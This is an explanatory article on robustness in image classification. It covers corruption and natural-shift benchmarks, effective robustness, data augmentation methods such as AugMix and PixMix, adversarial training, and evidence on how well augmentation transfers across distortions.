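# Data augmentation and pre-training for robustness: what they buy, and whether they make models generalize as people do

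## What do robustness, data augmentation and pre-training mean?

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs differ from its training data. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image recognition, where they can easily blur a photograph or replace it with a drawing and count the extra mistakes. The two methods that do most to reduce those mistakes are data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the examples, and pre-training, which is training on a very large general dataset first. Researchers usually compare models with people. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, point out that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people much, and that people also cope with abstract changes in structure and style.

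### Classifiers and their data

A classifier is a program that takes an input and outputs a label from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a dog, it should output "dog". To build one, engineers collect many images with correct labels (the training data), and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those labels. They then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on test data, which are images they held back from training. The test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so a high score shows only that the classifier works on new images from that source.

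Four kinds of model come up repeatedly. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small filters that slide across it; AlexNet and ResNet-50 are two common reference points. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, using an architecture borrowed from language processing (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to match 400 million internet images with their captions (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). A vision-language model, or VLM, is any model whose training combines images with text, including CLIP and chatbots that accept pictures.

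### One dog, four pictures

Suppose a classifier trained only on ordinary, clear photographs correctly labels a photograph of a golden retriever. It may still mislabel a blurred copy, a pencil drawing of the same dog, and a copy that looks identical but has had its pixel values shifted by tiny amounts chosen to produce a wrong answer. The right label for all three is "golden retriever".

Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues define this formally as a change in the joint distribution P(X, Y) between training and testing, where X is the image and Y is the label. Most robustness tests are meant to test a narrower case called covariate shift, in which the mix of images P(X) changes but P(Y|X), the distribution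 of labels for a given image, does not. Inputs of a kind that is absent from the training data, or very rare in it, are out-of-distribution (OOD). Whether an image is OOD therefore depends on the model. A pencil drawing is OOD for a network trained only on photographs, but probably not for one trained on data from a large part of the web.

The blurred dog is a corruption, a synthetic degradation that a researcher can apply to any image at a chosen strength. The drawing is a natural shift, where "natural" means only that nobody edited an existing test image to produce it. A new photograph of the dog from behind, or lying on a kitchen table, would also count.

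The last picture is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a fast method for making one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The method computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the model's error, then moves every pixel a very small step in that direction. Each step has little effect alone, but an image has many pixels and the steps all push the output the same way. The usual illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), is a panda that a network labels as a gibbon after a change too small for a standard 8-bit image file to store. An example is adversarial if someone designed it to cause a mistake, even if the change is visible. Researchers first observed the effect in 2013 and were still studying it in 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small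 Adversarial Perturbations* appeared.

Robustness to blur and robustness to adversarial changes are also measured differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions that don't depend on the model. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy that an attacker can force with changes below some fixed size. High average accuracy is weak evidence of high worst-case accuracy, so from here on "robustness" on its own means the non-adversarial kind.

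### ImageNet and the tests built on it

Nearly all the standard tests are based on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The version in general use comes from an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organizers gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to check whether each one showed the intended object. When the organizers spot-checked 1,500 test images, they found five labeling errors. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, so "dog" would not be an acceptable answer for the retriever.

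ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built, is the standard test of corruptions. They took the validation images and applied 15 corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), each at five severities. Fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. Their remedy was to divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

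$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, which researchers usually multiply by 100. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7. It scores 66 on fog, meaning it makes about two thirds as many mistakes as AlexNet, and 89 on frosted-glass blur, where it is only slightly better than AlexNet.

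That last figure makes ResNet-50 look more robust than it is. On clean images, ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55% as many mistakes. Its advantage shrinks when the images are degraded. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clean error before dividing, they found a negligible change in robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks had a better mCE because they were better at recognizing objects in general.

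The other tests use natural shifts. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and tattoos. These differ clearly from the original ImageNet, whose labelers were told to leave renditions out. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs in those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch covers only black-and-white sketches, but it includes all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google for black-and-white images using "sketch of" followed by each class name. They removed unsuitable results by hand and, where a class had too few images left, added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50 per class.

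ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 difficult, unedited photographs. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images for 200 classes and discarded those that ResNet-50 models got right. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures, had 8,925 left after this filter, cut those to 1,452 to avoid repeating the same few confusions, and picked 80 by hand. ResNet-50's failure on the set is uninformative because the images were selected to make it fail. But DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the filtering, got only about 2% right, while the team put human accuracy at roughly 90%. Different networks evidently shared weaknesses that people did not have. Djolonga and colleagues caution, however, that ImageNet-A carries a strong selection bias.

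To build *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint assigned at random, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. The 50,000 images cover 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet, and on the overlap the performance of leading models dropped by 40–45%. The terms of use forbid training on the images. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objects that many of the scenes contain several things, so a model may fail because it names the wrong object in the picture, not because it can't recognize the right one. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, report that recent models' scores on several of these tests are saturating.

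### Effective robustness

The problem with ResNet-50's mCE is a general one. A model that is better at everything will also be better on shifted data, so crediting the whole improvement to robustness would be misleading. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops 14 points from the standard test, compared with only five for the first.

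Their solution starts from a regularity in real models. They plotted 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training, putting standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. After a rescaling of the axes the points fell close to a straight line, nearly perfectly so for ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. (ImageNet-A was an exception: the line has a kink at ResNet-50's accuracy, as one would expect from how the set came about.) The line gives a prediction, β, of the shifted accuracy that usually goes with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

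$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 55% on some shifted set. A model that scores 75% and 62% then has an effective robustness of 7 points. If models that score 85% on ImageNet usually score 66% on the shifted set, a model with exactly those scores has an effective robustness of zero, even though it beats the first model on both tests. Seven points would have been large in 2020, when the accurate models that Taori and colleagues singled out on newly collected datasets had an effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points.

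Effective robustness measures distance from what is usual, so the 7-point model still loses 13 points to the shift. A training method can also raise effective robustness while making a model worse. Suppose a method took an ordinary model from 75% on the standard test and 55% on the shifted test to 60% and 50%. The line predicts 42% on the shifted test for a model at 60%, so effective robustness would rise from 0 to 8 points, even though the model would get more images wrong on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes, which here is minus 5 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

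### Augmentation, pre-training, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. For example, a mirrored, cropped or speckled copy of the retriever image can be added with the label "golden retriever". The aim is often invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes in that way. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that engineers usually choose changes they expect in the test data, such as small sideways shifts. Training on adversarial examples is also data augmentation, but the altered inputs would hardly ever occur naturally.

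Pre-training happens before a model is trained for a particular task. It uses large datasets that are often loosely labeled. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, compared models with ordinary ImageNet training to one first trained on about 14 million labeled images in some 21,000 classes, and to another first trained on roughly a billion Instagram pictures with hashtags as labels. Pre-training can also work without class labels. CLIP, for example, used image captions instead.

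The usual next step is fine-tuning, in which the engineer starts with the pre-trained model's internal numbers and continues training on data from the task at hand, perhaps a few thousand veterinary photographs. Djolonga and colleagues point out that fine-tuning supplies examples from the new task, whereas a test of robustness to distribution shift uses a model that hasn't been trained on examples of the shifted data.

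Zero-shot use means applying a pre-trained model to a task without fine-tuning it. With CLIP, one writes a caption for every class, such as "A photo of a golden retriever", and picks the caption the model scores as the best match for the image. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. "Zero-shot" used to refer to recognizing kinds of object that were missing from training. Radford and colleagues use it more broadly, for datasets the model wasn't trained on, even if it has seen the same kinds of object elsewhere. CLIP's 400 million training images presumably included many golden retrievers.

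### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

All the scores so far depend only on how many images a model gets wrong, not on which ones. Suppose two models each label the same 100 pictures of dogs, some of them blurred or drawn, and both are 80% accurate. They may have failed on the same 20 pictures, or on 20 different ones each, with no failures in common. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect them to share about four failures (20% of 20).

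Real models diverge like this, even when they are closely related. Wang and colleagues trained an existing AlexNet a little further with a method meant to reduce its reliance on small local patterns. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose only slightly, from 12.0% to 13.1%. Both versions classified 5,025 sketches correctly, but the original got another 1,098 right that the new one missed, and the new one got 1,617 right that the original missed. The kinds of mistakes can differ too; for example, the original labeled one Afghan hound a mop.

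A person looking at that sketch might well have named the wrong breed, but would be unlikely to say "mop". In this sense, a model generalizes as people do if it fails on the same unfamiliar inputs as they do and mistakes them for the same things. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) therefore recommends comparing the error patterns of models and humans, in addition to "crude accuracy measures". The common score for this comparison is error consistency, which measures how far two observers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A method that raises a model's accuracy on blurred dogs from 60% to 80% has made it more robust to blur, but the gain does not predict whether people also get the remaining 20% wrong, which has to be measured separately.

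## How does data augmentation make a model robust?

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters or weights, to lower a loss, which is a score for how wrong the outputs are. In ordinary training the loss is an average over the original examples. With augmentation it becomes an average over altered copies as well:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y\big)\big]$$

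Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $f_\theta$ for the model, $x$ and $y$ for an image and its label, and $T$ for a randomly drawn alteration. $T$ can also leave the image unchanged, so the model still trains on the originals. The software usually draws a new alteration each time an image comes up, so nobody needs to store the altered copies. In 100 passes through the data, the model sees about 100 versions of the same golden retriever image.

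Keeping the original label makes sense only if it is still correct after the alteration, which is not always the case. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) shows a bird whose swapped colors may make it a different kind of bird. If they do, training on that copy with the original label would teach the model a mistake.

### The simplest case: noise on a linear model

It is easiest to see what the extra copies do in linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w \cdot x$, and the loss is the squared error. Add independent random noise $\xi$ to every input, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The expected loss on one example is then

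$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + 2(w\cdot x-y)\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\xi] + \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\xi)^2\big]$$

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. The last term equals $s^2\sum_i w_i^2$ because the noise on one input is independent of the noise on the others. So training on noisy copies has the same effect as training on the clean data with a penalty of $s^2$ times the sum of the squared weights.

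Suppose feature A equals the target and feature B equals a tenth of it. A model can predict the target perfectly by giving A a weight of 1 or B a weight of 10, and without noise both solutions have the same loss. With noise of standard deviation $s = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.01 \times 1^2 = 0.01$ for using A and $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$ for using B, so training leads the model to rely mainly on A. (If the squared target averages 1, the exact optimum puts a weight of about 0.98 on A and 0.10 on B.) B is penalized more because it carries its information in small differences, which noise of this size easily obscures.

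Training would still favor A if people judged the target by B and never noticed A, because this calculation does not depend on which feature a person would use. Changing the alteration can change the result. With noise of $s = 1$ on A and $s = 0.01$ on B, the penalties become 1 and 0.01, and training favors B. Augmentation selects features that survive the alteration, so it will make a model rely on the features people use only if those are the ones that survive.

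Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to nonlinear models such as neural networks. For small noise of variance $\eta^2$, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $y_k$ is the network's $k$-th output. The model pays for every output that changes quickly when an input changes. In a linear model these derivatives are simply the weights, so this is the same penalty as before (the extra factor of one half is there because Bishop also halves the squared error).

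The nonlinear version is approximate because Bishop expanded the network's output as a series in the noise and dropped the higher-order terms. A remaining term with second derivatives vanishes at the minimum if the network is flexible enough to output the average target for each input. Bishop's formula does not give the size of the effect for common image augmentations. Rotating a photograph by 15 degrees, for example, changes many pixels by large amounts and changes neighboring pixels together. The point about which features survive probably still holds, since it depends only on the loss being higher for models that use fragile features.

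### AugMix, step by step

If a model trains on one kind of alteration, it may learn to cope with just that one. Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix to avoid this by making the copies very varied while keeping each one recognizable. The procedure for a single image is:

1. Draw three operations at random from a list that includes rotating the image and posterizing it (reducing the number of color levels). Apply the first, the first two or all three in sequence, again at random. This is one chain.
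2. Do the same twice more, starting from the original image each time, to get three altered versions.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 and average the three versions, pixel by pixel, with those weights.
4. Draw one more random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the original with that average: $x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.

For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m = 0.6$, the final image is 60% original, and the three chains contribute 20%, 12% and 8%. Applying many operations in sequence would also produce variety, but the image can quickly become unrecognizable. Averaging the outputs of several short chains and mixing in some of the original limits how much the final image differs from the original.

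AugMix also changes the loss. For every training image the procedure makes two mixed copies, and the classifier outputs a probability distribution over the labels for each of the three pictures. If $M$ is the average of these distributions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{1}\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{2}\,\|\,M]\big)$$

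KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are identical. If the classifier gives "golden retriever" a probability of 90% on the original and 30% on a mixed copy, JS is positive, and training pushes the outputs closer together. The total loss is the ordinary loss on the original plus a constant times JS, so the label is used only with the original image, and the copies affect training only through the JS term.

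Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part of AugMix contributes on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the test images. A standard network had an error rate of 26.9%. Training on single random chains reduced it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency term to those chains gave 14.7%. Mixing the chains without the consistency term gave 13.1%, and full AugMix gave 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from random variety, even though the team had removed every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions. More mixing isn't always better, since combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends pairs of different training images and their labels, raised the error to 13.3%.

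### What the other methods alter

RandAugment uses a similar list of operations but doesn't mix the results. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) designed it to replace AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for a good recipe among about $10^{32}$ possibilities. RandAugment has two settings. $N$ is the number of operations applied to each image, drawn with equal probability from a list of 14, and $M$ is the strength they all share. With $N = 2$, there are $14^2 = 196$ possible sequences of operations.

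The best strength depended on the model and the data. Larger networks did best with stronger distortion, as one might expect, since they can memorize their training examples more easily. Larger training sets also did best with stronger distortion, which is more surprising because small ones would seem to benefit more from it. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that heavy distortion of a small dataset leaves too little signal to learn from. A strength tuned on a small experiment is therefore likely to be too weak for a large one.

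*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training images with unrelated pictures. The team downloaded 14,230 fractals and added 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic images made to activate particular parts of a network as strongly as possible. Half the time, the procedure first applies one standard operation to the training image. It then runs up to four rounds of mixing, each of which adds or multiplies the pixel values of the current image with those of either a freshly altered copy of the original or one of the unrelated pictures. The label stays the same, so a retriever overlaid with a fractal is still labeled "golden retriever". The team chose these pictures because they contain organized structure, such as contours and junctions, that random noise lacks. A model trained on them therefore has to ignore irrelevant structure as well as noise.

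DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in the same paper as ImageNet-R, distorts training images by passing them through a damaged neural network. The network is one that outputs images, such as one built for image compression. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the damage can consist of flipping the sign of some weights or randomly switching off signals inside the network. The output still shows the retriever, but with distortions that nobody designed individually. DeepAugment picks a new set of damaged weights about once every twenty images.

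In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) describe training on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet made with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The retriever keeps its outline, but its fur may turn into brushstrokes. Since the brushstrokes have nothing to do with the label, texture no longer helps predict it, but shape still does. This is like putting the noise on feature A alone. A later section discusses whether this training also makes a model's errors more like people's.

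### Adversarial training

All the methods so far draw their alterations at random. Adversarial training uses the worst alteration it can find. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Compared with the first formula in this section, a maximum has replaced the average over $T$. Each training step has two parts. The procedure first searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, usually in several small steps. Then it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the image it has found. A theorem of Danskin's justifies this alternation: if the search has found the true worst case, adjusting the parameters against it also lowers the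 worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smoother loss than real networks have, and the search may miss the true worst case, so in practice the support for the method is partly experimental.

In the two-feature example, the worst change of total length 0.1 adds 0.01 to the error if the model uses A and 1 if it uses B, the same as random noise did. The two methods differ much more when there are many inputs. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values. For a linear model with that many inputs, the worst change moves the output about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as a typical random change of the same total length. A model can therefore learn to tolerate a lot of random noise and still have very little protection against an attacker.

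### A theory based on flat minima

Bishop's result covers only small noise. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, try to explain why any label-preserving augmentation should help against any distribution shift. They treat the loss as a landscape, where each location is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves the parameters toward a low point, or minimum. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply, and flat if they barely change it. Earlier work had linked flat minima to better performance on new data.

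The argument assumes that every image within some radius $\gamma_A > 0$ of an original image has a positive probability density of being generated as an augmented copy of it. A method that produces only strongly altered images fails this condition.

Next, they show that changing the input is interchangeable with changing the parameters. Take a model with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, with $w = 2$ and $x = 5$, which outputs 10. Raising $x$ by 0.5 gives 11, and so does raising $w$ by 0.2. For a network, they approximate the output as linear in small changes and solve $J_\theta\Delta = J_x\delta$ for a parameter change $\Delta$ that matches an input change $\delta$. Here $J_\theta$ and $J_x$ contain the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and inputs. A network has many more parameters than outputs, so a solution exists if $J_\theta$ has full rank.

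Combining the two shows that the minimum is flat. If the loss is zero for every image in the ball, it must also be zero for every parameter setting in a matching ball around $\theta$. The radius of this second ball is at least $\gamma_A$ divided by a ratio that depends on the two sets of derivatives. The ratio is about 263 for the values that Yoo and Yoon measured on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The guarantee seems fairly loose, since the radius shrinks by that factor between images and parameters, although Yoo and Yoon consider the values moderate enough to avoid a loose bound.

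The last step is a generalization bound, an upper limit on the error under a shifted distribution $\mathcal{T}$ when the training data come from $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\text{error on } \mathcal{T} \;<\; \text{training loss on the copies} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{T}) \;+\; \text{complexity term}$$

Div measures how different the two distributions are. The complexity term shrinks as $\gamma_A$ grows, so better coverage of the neighborhood tightens the limit.

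### How far the theory holds

The proofs are severely idealized because they consider only models with zero loss, including on every augmented copy. If the copies filled a ball around each image, such a model would be right everywhere in the ball, and no attack smaller than the radius could succeed. Real models are far less robust. In experiments published by Yoo and Yoon in 2026, a network trained with AugMix on CIFAR-10 got 70.76% of images wrong under attacks limited to a distance of 0.5, compared with 77.61% for one with standard training.

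The flatness theorem also compares only the sharpest possible solutions with and without augmentation. For the case without augmentation, the proof uses a model with zero loss on the training points and positive loss everywhere else. Ordinary training may never produce such a model, so the theorem doesn't establish that augmentation leads to a flatter minimum in a typical run.

The bound has a different problem, which is that it permits any error rate for most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Half of Div is the total variation distance, which is close to 1 whenever it is easy to tell which distribution an image came from, as it is with clean photographs and visibly noisy ones. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound doesn't limit it in these cases. At best, the bound suggests that more coverage reduces error.

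Yoo and Yoon tested that direction with five methods. One of them, StyleAug, repaints training images in random styles and is distinct from Stylized-ImageNet. They measured how often each method produces copies close to the original, then trained a network with each method and tested it on corrupted images. The distances for the two datasets are not comparable because the ImageNet images have many more pixels.

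| Method | CIFAR-10 copies within distance 0.5 | Error on CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet copies within distance 50 | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 30.54% | – | 69.37% |
| AugMix | 9.59% | 15.24% | 3.17% | 69.34% |
| RandAugment | 3.91% | 19.65% | 1.04% | 66.88% |
| PixMix | 0.15% | 10.60% | 1.69% | 61.51% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 31.92% | 3.11% | 56.68% |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 30.50% | 0.08% | 75.52% |

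The broad pattern fits. On CIFAR-10, the three methods with a noticeable share of nearby copies reduced the error a lot, and the other two did not. DeepAugment leaves the neighborhood almost empty on CIFAR-10 and fills it on ImageNet, and it helped only on ImageNet. But density is a poor guide to the size of the gain. PixMix produces far fewer nearby copies than AugMix on CIFAR-10 and was the most robust method there, while AugMix has the densest coverage on ImageNet and gained 0.03 points. (That near-zero result may be due to the setup, a ResNet-18 trained for 50 passes. In the original AugMix experiments, a ResNet-50 trained for 180 passes improved from an mCE of 80.6 to 68.4.)

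The measurements also don't quite test the condition, because they show how many copies are close to the original but not the directions in which those copies differ from it. An AugMix copy depends on about a dozen random numbers (the mixing weights and the strengths of up to nine operations), whereas a CIFAR image has 3,072 values. AugMix copies can't fill a ball in a space that large, however many of them are nearby, so strictly speaking AugMix fails the condition it is supposed to illustrate.

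The evidence linking flatness to robustness is mixed. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix led to flatter minima than standard training on both CIFAR datasets, by all three measures used. But by one of those measures, DeepAugment led to the flattest minimum on CIFAR-10 (67.74, against 168.83 for standard training, where lower is flatter), and it made the network slightly less robust. Yoo and Yoon call coverage "a strong but not exclusive factor" in flatness.

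Combining methods tests the theory more sharply. If the theory is right, adding AugMix to a method that leaves the neighborhood empty should help a great deal, and combining two methods that leave it empty should help little. In Yoo and Yoon's results for CIFAR-10-C, adding AugMix to DeepAugment cut the error from 31.92% to 15.04%. But AugMix alone reached 15.24%, so DeepAugment contributed almost nothing, and AugMix with StyleAug had an error of 19.02%, worse than AugMix alone. DeepAugment and StyleAug both leave the neighborhood empty, yet combining them cut the error to 24.84%, 5.66 points below the better of the two alone and a larger gain than the theory predicted.

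They also added AugMix to adversarial training, reasoning that adversarial changes are too small to prepare a model for large shifts. The error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 24.12% to 15.39%, again about what AugMix achieves by itself. Under attacks that can change every pixel by a small fixed amount, the error rose from 94.55% to 98.40%. The adversarially trained network already failed on nearly all of these attacks without AugMix, so we can't infer much from this experiment about stronger versions of adversarial training.

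AugMix and DeepAugment cover ImageNet neighborhoods about equally densely, so neither left an empty one for the other to fill, but they still worked better together. Hendrycks and colleagues report that adding AugMix to DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 60.4 to 53.6. The two-feature example suggests a simpler reason than coverage. DeepAugment's damaged compression network and AugMix's blend of rotated copies spoil different features, so a model trained on both has fewer fragile features left to rely on.

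## Which changes in the input does augmentation protect against?

Augmentation protects a model mainly against changes that resemble those it was trained on. A network trained on one kind of noise can recognize objects in that noise better than people do, yet come close to guessing in another kind. Robustness to synthetic corruptions has carried over poorly to new photographs, though better to drawings and other changes of style. Most of this evidence comes from networks built between 2018 and 2021, so the exact error rates are out of date, but a robot-control experiment from 2026 shows a similar pattern.

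### From one kind of noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared networks with people on twelve kinds of image distortion, including noise, blur, rotation and reduced contrast. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise to interrupt further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories such as dog, car or chair. Only three to six people took part in each experiment, but the experiments totaled 82,880 trials. Three standard ImageNet networks did about as well as people when only the colors changed, and worse on all the other distortions.

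The team then trained new ResNet-50 networks on distorted images. A network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin, so the architecture can evidently handle heavy noise and blur. The benefit rarely extended to other distortions. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

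Training on more kinds of distortion did little to protect networks against a kind they had not seen. One network was trained on every distortion in the test set except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on the distortions they had seen, but they correctly classified only 11–14% of images with the noise left out of their training. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

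The comparison with people has a gap here, because nobody measured human accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues relied on informal comparisons, which suggested that people would find both noises about equally hard. They also point out that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognize objects through one. (Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, later compared the errors of these distortion-trained networks with people's, which a later section discusses.)

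The failure is surprising given the linear model of the previous section, in which two noises with the same variance have the same effect. But a deep network can also learn to undo one particular distortion. For example, it could learn to discount pixels that are completely black or white, which would not help against uniform noise. Hendrycks and colleagues call this memorizing the training distortion.

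### Fine detail and broad changes in brightness

Training on noise improves a model's accuracy on some other corruptions and lowers it on a few. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the difference in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly, like the gradual darkening of a sky, while high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, like the texture of fur. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise has a much larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does, whereas fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the low ones.

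Ordinary networks can use fine detail that people hardly notice. Yin and colleagues trained networks on images with the low frequencies filtered out, and the networks reached over 50% accuracy on ImageNet from features that were nearly invisible to people. Noise hides this detail, so training on noisy copies of images makes a network rely more on the lower frequencies, which fog and low contrast damage.

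To check this, the team added one wave pattern at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern of unit size with one frequency and direction, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. On CIFAR-10, a network with standard training was very sensitive to these patterns at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise (random amounts drawn from a bell curve) or on adversarial examples were much less sensitive at high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive at the very lowest.

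Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C followed the same pattern. The table shows some of the results, including those for AutoAugment and for networks trained on every corruption except the one they were tested on.

| Test images | Standard training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment | All other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 93.4% |
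| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% | 90.2% |

Average accuracy can hide this trade-off. Training with Gaussian noise raised mean accuracy over the corruptions from 77.3% to 82.9%. But the mCE, which Yin and colleagues calculated relative to the standard network, only fell from 100 to 98, because the noise-trained network made 2.8 times as many mistakes as the standard one in fog and 2.4 times as many at low contrast. AutoAugment, a varied set of augmentations tuned for accuracy on clean images, had an mCE of 64. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, even though the team had removed its brightness and contrast operations.

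Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't always protect against it. When Yin and colleagues trained on noise that matched the frequencies of fog, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest. They suspect that low frequencies are harder to ignore because photographs carry so much of their information there. The frequency account explains the side effects of noise training fairly well, but it is a poor guide to choosing an augmentation for fog.

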